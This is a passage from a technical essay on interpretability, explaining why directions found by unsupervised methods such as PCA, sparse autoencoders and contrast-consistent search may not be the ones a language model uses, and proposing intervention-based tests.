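| Directions all round the circle | 2.67 |

The last value is the average length of an activation, which is the lowest any dictionary can reach. With enough entries, a dictionary whose directions cover the plane therefore scores better on the objective than one with only the two true directions. If only one feature were active at a time, the true write directions would reach the minimum too. The objective works much better for rare features, such as a particular word, than for a variable like z₁ that has a value at every token.

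### Better fit and better features

In the mixtures of factor analysers, lower reconstruction error didn't reliably mean more useful features. In one Gemma layer, the error fell from 1.10 to 0.90 and then 0.80 as the number of regions increased. Steering did not improve consistently, and the regions became narrower, with more of them covering a single word. *From Directions to Regions* concludes that autoencoders reconstruct better in every setting, but in its results the largest mixture had a lower error than the autoencoders in two of the four layers.

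Testing the fit on held-out data would detect overfitting, but it can't distinguish between solutions that fit equally well, such as two rotations within a region or two sets of nonlinear sources. According to Barez and colleagues, the known problems of autoencoders include instability across random seeds, duplicate features and features that never activate.

Researchers also have to choose the number of regions, the block sizes, the bandwidth and the sparsity penalty. They often choose such settings by their results on a labelled benchmark. For neighbour distance minimisation, the result was 0.52 or 0.71 depending on the settings, and a researcher studying a model without known circuits would need another way to choose them.

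## Why a prominent direction need not be one the model uses

Every method so far uses only activations, not the weights of later layers. A direction can have high variance, heavy tails or slow changes, and the rest of the network may still not use it.

### Two models with the same activations

Suppose two copies of a model are identical up to the layer where we record the running example's activations, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, so both give the same activation matrix. In copy A, the next layer computes w · x with w = (1, −0.577), so its output depends only on the task variable z₁. In copy B, the next layer uses w = (0, 1.155), so its output depends only on the nuisance z₂.

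| | Copy A (reads z₁) | Copy B (reads z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA's first component | 57.1° | 57.1° |
| ICA's least Gaussian read vector | −30° | −30° |
| Slowest read vector | −30° | −30° |
| Accuracy of a trained probe for z₁ | 100% | 100% |
| Output after removing z₁ along a₁ | Always zero | Unchanged |

Slow feature analysis ranks z₁ first in both copies, although copy B never uses it. PCA's first component mostly follows z₂, so it happens to match what copy B uses. More data or a better algorithm would not reveal which variable a copy uses, because that depends on the later weights. Labels would not reveal it either, since a probe reads z₁ perfectly in both copies. Only the intervention in the last row distinguishes them.

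Two models can also use a feature in the same way but have different activation statistics. If we shrink a₁ to a tenth of its length and make the next layer's read vector ten times as long, copy A computes the same thing as before, but the task variable's share of the variance falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This rescaling affects PCA but not ICA or slow feature analysis, which whiten the data first.

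### Contrast-consistent search

One response is to look for a direction with a logical property that the target variable must have. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for truth. If a model represents how likely a statement is to be true, the probabilities of that statement and its negation should add up to one.

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations x⁺ and x⁻.
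2. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each x⁺ and the mean of all the "No" activations from each x⁻, so that the answer word itself no longer separates them.
3. Train a probe p(x) = σ(θ · x + b) to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term enforces consistency, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Training needs no labels, although researchers usually use some afterwards to decide which side of the probe means "true".

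Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition doesn't single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, with value 1 or 0. Suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss on each pair is

[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible value. A second theorem starts from any probe and replaces p with 1 − p on the questions where its answer differs from h. The new probe classifies by h and has the same loss, provided that the second term treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike.

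These theorems show only that such probes exist. The probes may not be linear, and training may not find them, so the experiments tested what the method finds in practice.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They ran CCS, PCA on the differences within pairs, and k-means clustering on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS's results depended on its random starting point, and many of its 50 runs identified the extra word with 100 per cent accuracy.

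This is surprising at first, because both members of a pair end in the same extra word, so whatever the word adds on its own cancels in the difference. Only something that depends on the combination of answer and extra word can remain. The activations must therefore encode this combination, even though the task doesn't require it.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may detect only whether the answer repeats the word Alice used, not what she believes.

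In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion from worked examples. She classified texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she opposed capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while still classifying other topics well. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the correct topic.

The failures were not universal. The distractions had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. In topic classification with Chinchilla, "Banana" and "Shed" had little effect on PCA and k-means. Ordinary changes of wording could also affect accuracy. On questions about common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods were more accurate when Chinchilla was told to interpret each question literally.

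CCS and PCA also agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA has no consistency condition. This suggests that CCS's results depend mostly on the contrast pairs. In a discussion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a probability of more than 95 per cent that CCS would not directly help with AI alignment, and about 70 per cent for consistency-based methods in general. They expect such methods to keep failing to distinguish what a model knows from how it represents other people's beliefs, since those beliefs can be just as consistent.

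These experiments show that the most prominent direction need not be the one the researcher wants, but they don't show that the model ignores it. If everyone in the prompt copies Alice, her opinion is useful for predicting the next word, so the model may well use it. Testing this would require changing the activations along that direction and measuring the effect on the output, which Farquhar and colleagues did not do.

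### Later tests on more realistic data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 and a wider range of methods, including prompting. It used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, and added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair.

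| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with the solution | Drop of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense. But they did not measure prominence separately, so this explanation partly restates the result.

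Another test used a competing feature that was already in the data. Its statements came from politicians and varied in both accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated in this dataset. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined 128 or 256 principal components. Neither ensembles nor adding labelled examples from an easier task solved the problem in general.

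The data also limit which directions can be prominent. A variable that hardly varies in the sample contributes almost nothing to the sample's covariance, however much the model relies on it. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe computer commands, no unsupervised method distinguished safe from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. On mathematics, though, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, which is not what we would expect from this argument.

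Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods can fail silently. People most want these methods when they can't label the answers themselves, so they also can't notice when a method has found political leaning instead of truth.

### Important features with little variance

A feature can also be important and still be hard to see in the model's activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy fact was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

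Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained around 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature but gave no information about the hard one.

But the network used both features. For each one, Lampinen and colleagues added multiples of the difference between the activations predicted for its two values to the network's activations, or subtracted them. This changed the network's answer about that feature but not its answer about the other, unless the shift was extremely large. A much smaller shift was enough for the hard feature. As in copy A with the shortened write direction, the output layer responds strongly to a small signal.

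Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Rarer features also accounted for less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, even though the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. In some image networks with residual connections, however, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

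This network used the prominent direction, but concluding that the faint one didn't matter would have been a mistake.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

In an informal 2025 essay, a group of interpretability researchers distinguished features of the activations, which give a short description of the numbers in a layer, from features of the model, which give a simple description of how the model computes. Methods that decompose one layer at a time look for features of the activations, and these are not guaranteed to be features of the model.

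In one example, a model takes two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as unrelated. A decomposition of its activations will find the curve, which is a property of the data that the model doesn't use. Including more layers in the decomposition doesn't necessarily help, because if the next layer only rotates x and y, the curve appears there too.

As another example, suppose a model processes red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can represent each object with one active feature, such as "red square", or with two, such as "red" and "square". The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, so the autoencoder learns combinations that the model never uses as units. The penalty can favour separate features when several are active at once. If three features from each of two groups are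 active, representing them separately takes 3 + 3 = 6 active features, while representing all their combinations takes 3 × 3 = 9.

The last example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Each neuron computes a bent line, and the next layer sums their outputs with weights w_out. The activations trace a curve through ten dimensions, but the model uses only the curve's projection onto w_out. That direction can't be identified from the curve's shape. A large model may compute thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons, and a decomposition could return many directions that seem only partly meaningful.

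Critics replied in the comments that these examples don't justify giving up on activations. They argued that knowing a model represents red squares is useful even if the model handles red and square separately, and that one can combine the effects of red squares and red circles to recover the effect of "red". The researchers answered that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which also contain everything the model knows. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to find the units in which the model works, and this requires information about the later computation. They agreed that their argument didn't prove that activation-based methods fail.

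Several people suggested intervening on a feature to test whether the model uses it. The researchers agreed that this gives some evidence, but objected that we often don't know what the correct effect would be. A direction close to the true one would have a similar effect. The objection is fair if the aim is a complete account of the model, but it matters less to someone who only wants to steer or monitor one behaviour.

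### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any structure a method finds in it comes from the input or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance.

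A language model scored the features by writing a description of each one and then judging whether highlighted words in new texts fitted it. Features from the trained and random networks scored about the same in many settings. In a further control, every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, which destroyed the word's identity. Scores fell to about chance, so the features of the random networks must come from recognisable words in the input.

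However, features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represent more abstract things, while most features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is sparse, since most words and concepts appear rarely, and that a random network preserves or amplifies this sparsity. They also cite cases where training made a clear difference, including one-layer language models and models that play chess.

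An untrained network would also be a useful control for the older methods. A word detector with very high kurtosis could appear in one, because each word still gets its own vector. Slow directions probably would too, because attention with random weights tends to average over earlier tokens fairly evenly, and a running average changes little from one token to the next. Shuffling the text shows that slowness depends on word order, but showing that it also depends on training requires a comparison with an untrained model.

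In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed its read or write vectors at random values, or let the write vectors change only slightly, and trained the rest as usual.

| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
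| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because it involves changing activations. Even a successful intervention is weak evidence for a set of features if partly random features perform equally well.

But the "random" autoencoders were only partly random. In the version with restricted movement, each write vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A vector that turned that far towards a real feature would have a cosine of about 0.6 with it, far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. In the other versions, training could still adjust either the read or the write vectors freely. So the scores can't confirm that an autoencoder found the right directions, but they also don't show that arbitrary directions work equally well.

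Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the true directions they recovered belonged to the most common features.

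### What gradients add

Gradients provide information about the later layers and take little compute. The gradient g of an output with respect to the activation x measures how fast the output changes as each coordinate of x changes. One reader of the 2025 essay tried the x² example and recovered the direction w_out by running PCA on gradients instead of activations. This works because the output is w_out · x, where x holds the ten neurons' values, so its gradient is w_out for every input.

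The gradient g, which shows what the model reads, also distinguishes the two copies of the running example. It is the read vector w, at −30°, in copy A and (0, 1.155), at 90°, in copy B. Multiplying by the covariance C, which shows how the quantity read varies in the data, turns these read vectors into write directions, since Cg is a₁ in copy A and 9a₂ in copy B.

With more complicated outputs, one can run PCA on the gradients from many inputs, using the average of ggᵀ without first subtracting the mean. In both copies the gradient is the same at every token, so subtracting the mean would leave only zeros.

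Gradient PCA doesn't necessarily separate features. If the output were z₁ + z₂, the gradient would always be (1, 0.577), a direction that recovers only the sum. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes, so a neuron that is currently off has a gradient of zero, even though a larger change might switch it on. The researcher must also choose which output to differentiate, and that choice brings in knowledge of the task.

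Other proposals use several layers at once, train a dictionary on gradient information, or decompose the weights directly. One researcher who tried to optimise for sparsity with gradient-based scores called the training very brittle.

### Why prominent directions may still be useful

Copies A and B were artificial, because we chose the next layer freely. Training adjusts all the layers together, and computing a feature that no later layer uses doesn't reduce the loss. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, should also favour giving useful features a strong signal, since reading a weak one takes large weights. Prominence and use are therefore likely to match to some extent, but the match may not be close, because the imbalance between easy and hard features generally persisted with weight decay. Information about input words may also stay in the residual stream long after the last layer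 that uses it.

Some of the interventions in earlier sections support a partial match between prominent directions and those the model uses. Editing Huang and Hahn's subspaces, Lubana and colleagues' slowly varying code or the selected principal components in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark could change the model's predictions. But most of these tests used the task to choose among components, so they don't show that the most prominent component is usually one the model uses.

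### Proposing directions and testing them

A reasonable approach is to find candidate directions with an unsupervised method, then use interventions to test which ones the model uses.

1. Split the documents into separate sets for finding, choosing and testing directions.
2. Run the method on the first set without labels. Save its original ranking, and a read vector w and write direction a for each component.
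3. Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model, and treat components that appear in both with suspicion.
4. Use the second set to choose a few candidates, and write down what should happen to the output when each one changes.
5. Change the candidates on the third set, and compare the effects with those of random directions that went through the same selection.

Testing thousands of components one by one would be slow, but gradients can narrow the list. Removing a component changes the output by roughly −(w · x)(g · a). For the task variable in the running example, this formula gives the exact changes, −z₁ in copy A and zero in copy B. In a real network the formula is only approximate, so the final test still needs full interventions.

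The write direction can determine whether an intervention changes the output. Suppose a researcher uses the component at −30° for both reading and writing in copy B, which ignores z₁. Take two inputs with the same z₂, where z₁ is −1 in the base input and +1 in the other. Replacing the base input's value on this component with the other's adds (1.5, −0.866) to the activation. This raises z₁ by 2 but also lowers z₂ by 1, so copy B's output changes, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses z₁. Adding 2a₁ instead raises z₁ by 2 without changing z₂, so the output stays the same.

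*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for* warns that replacing the activation in a subspace of a language model can have the intended effect on behaviour for misleading reasons. It helps to check the effect on other variables too, and to confirm both that adding the feature produces the behaviour and that removing it disrupts the behaviour.

Held-out inputs should also differ from those used to find the direction. A supposed truth direction should still separate true from false answers when the prompt includes Alice's opinion, the punctuation changes or the prompt uses a new template. If nobody can label the hard questions, researchers can still check the direction on easier ones where they know the answers. Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this by weighting principal components by how well they separated true from false answers on an easy number-comparison task. This did not reliably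 prevent failures, so a direction that tracks truth on easy questions may still track something else on hard ones.
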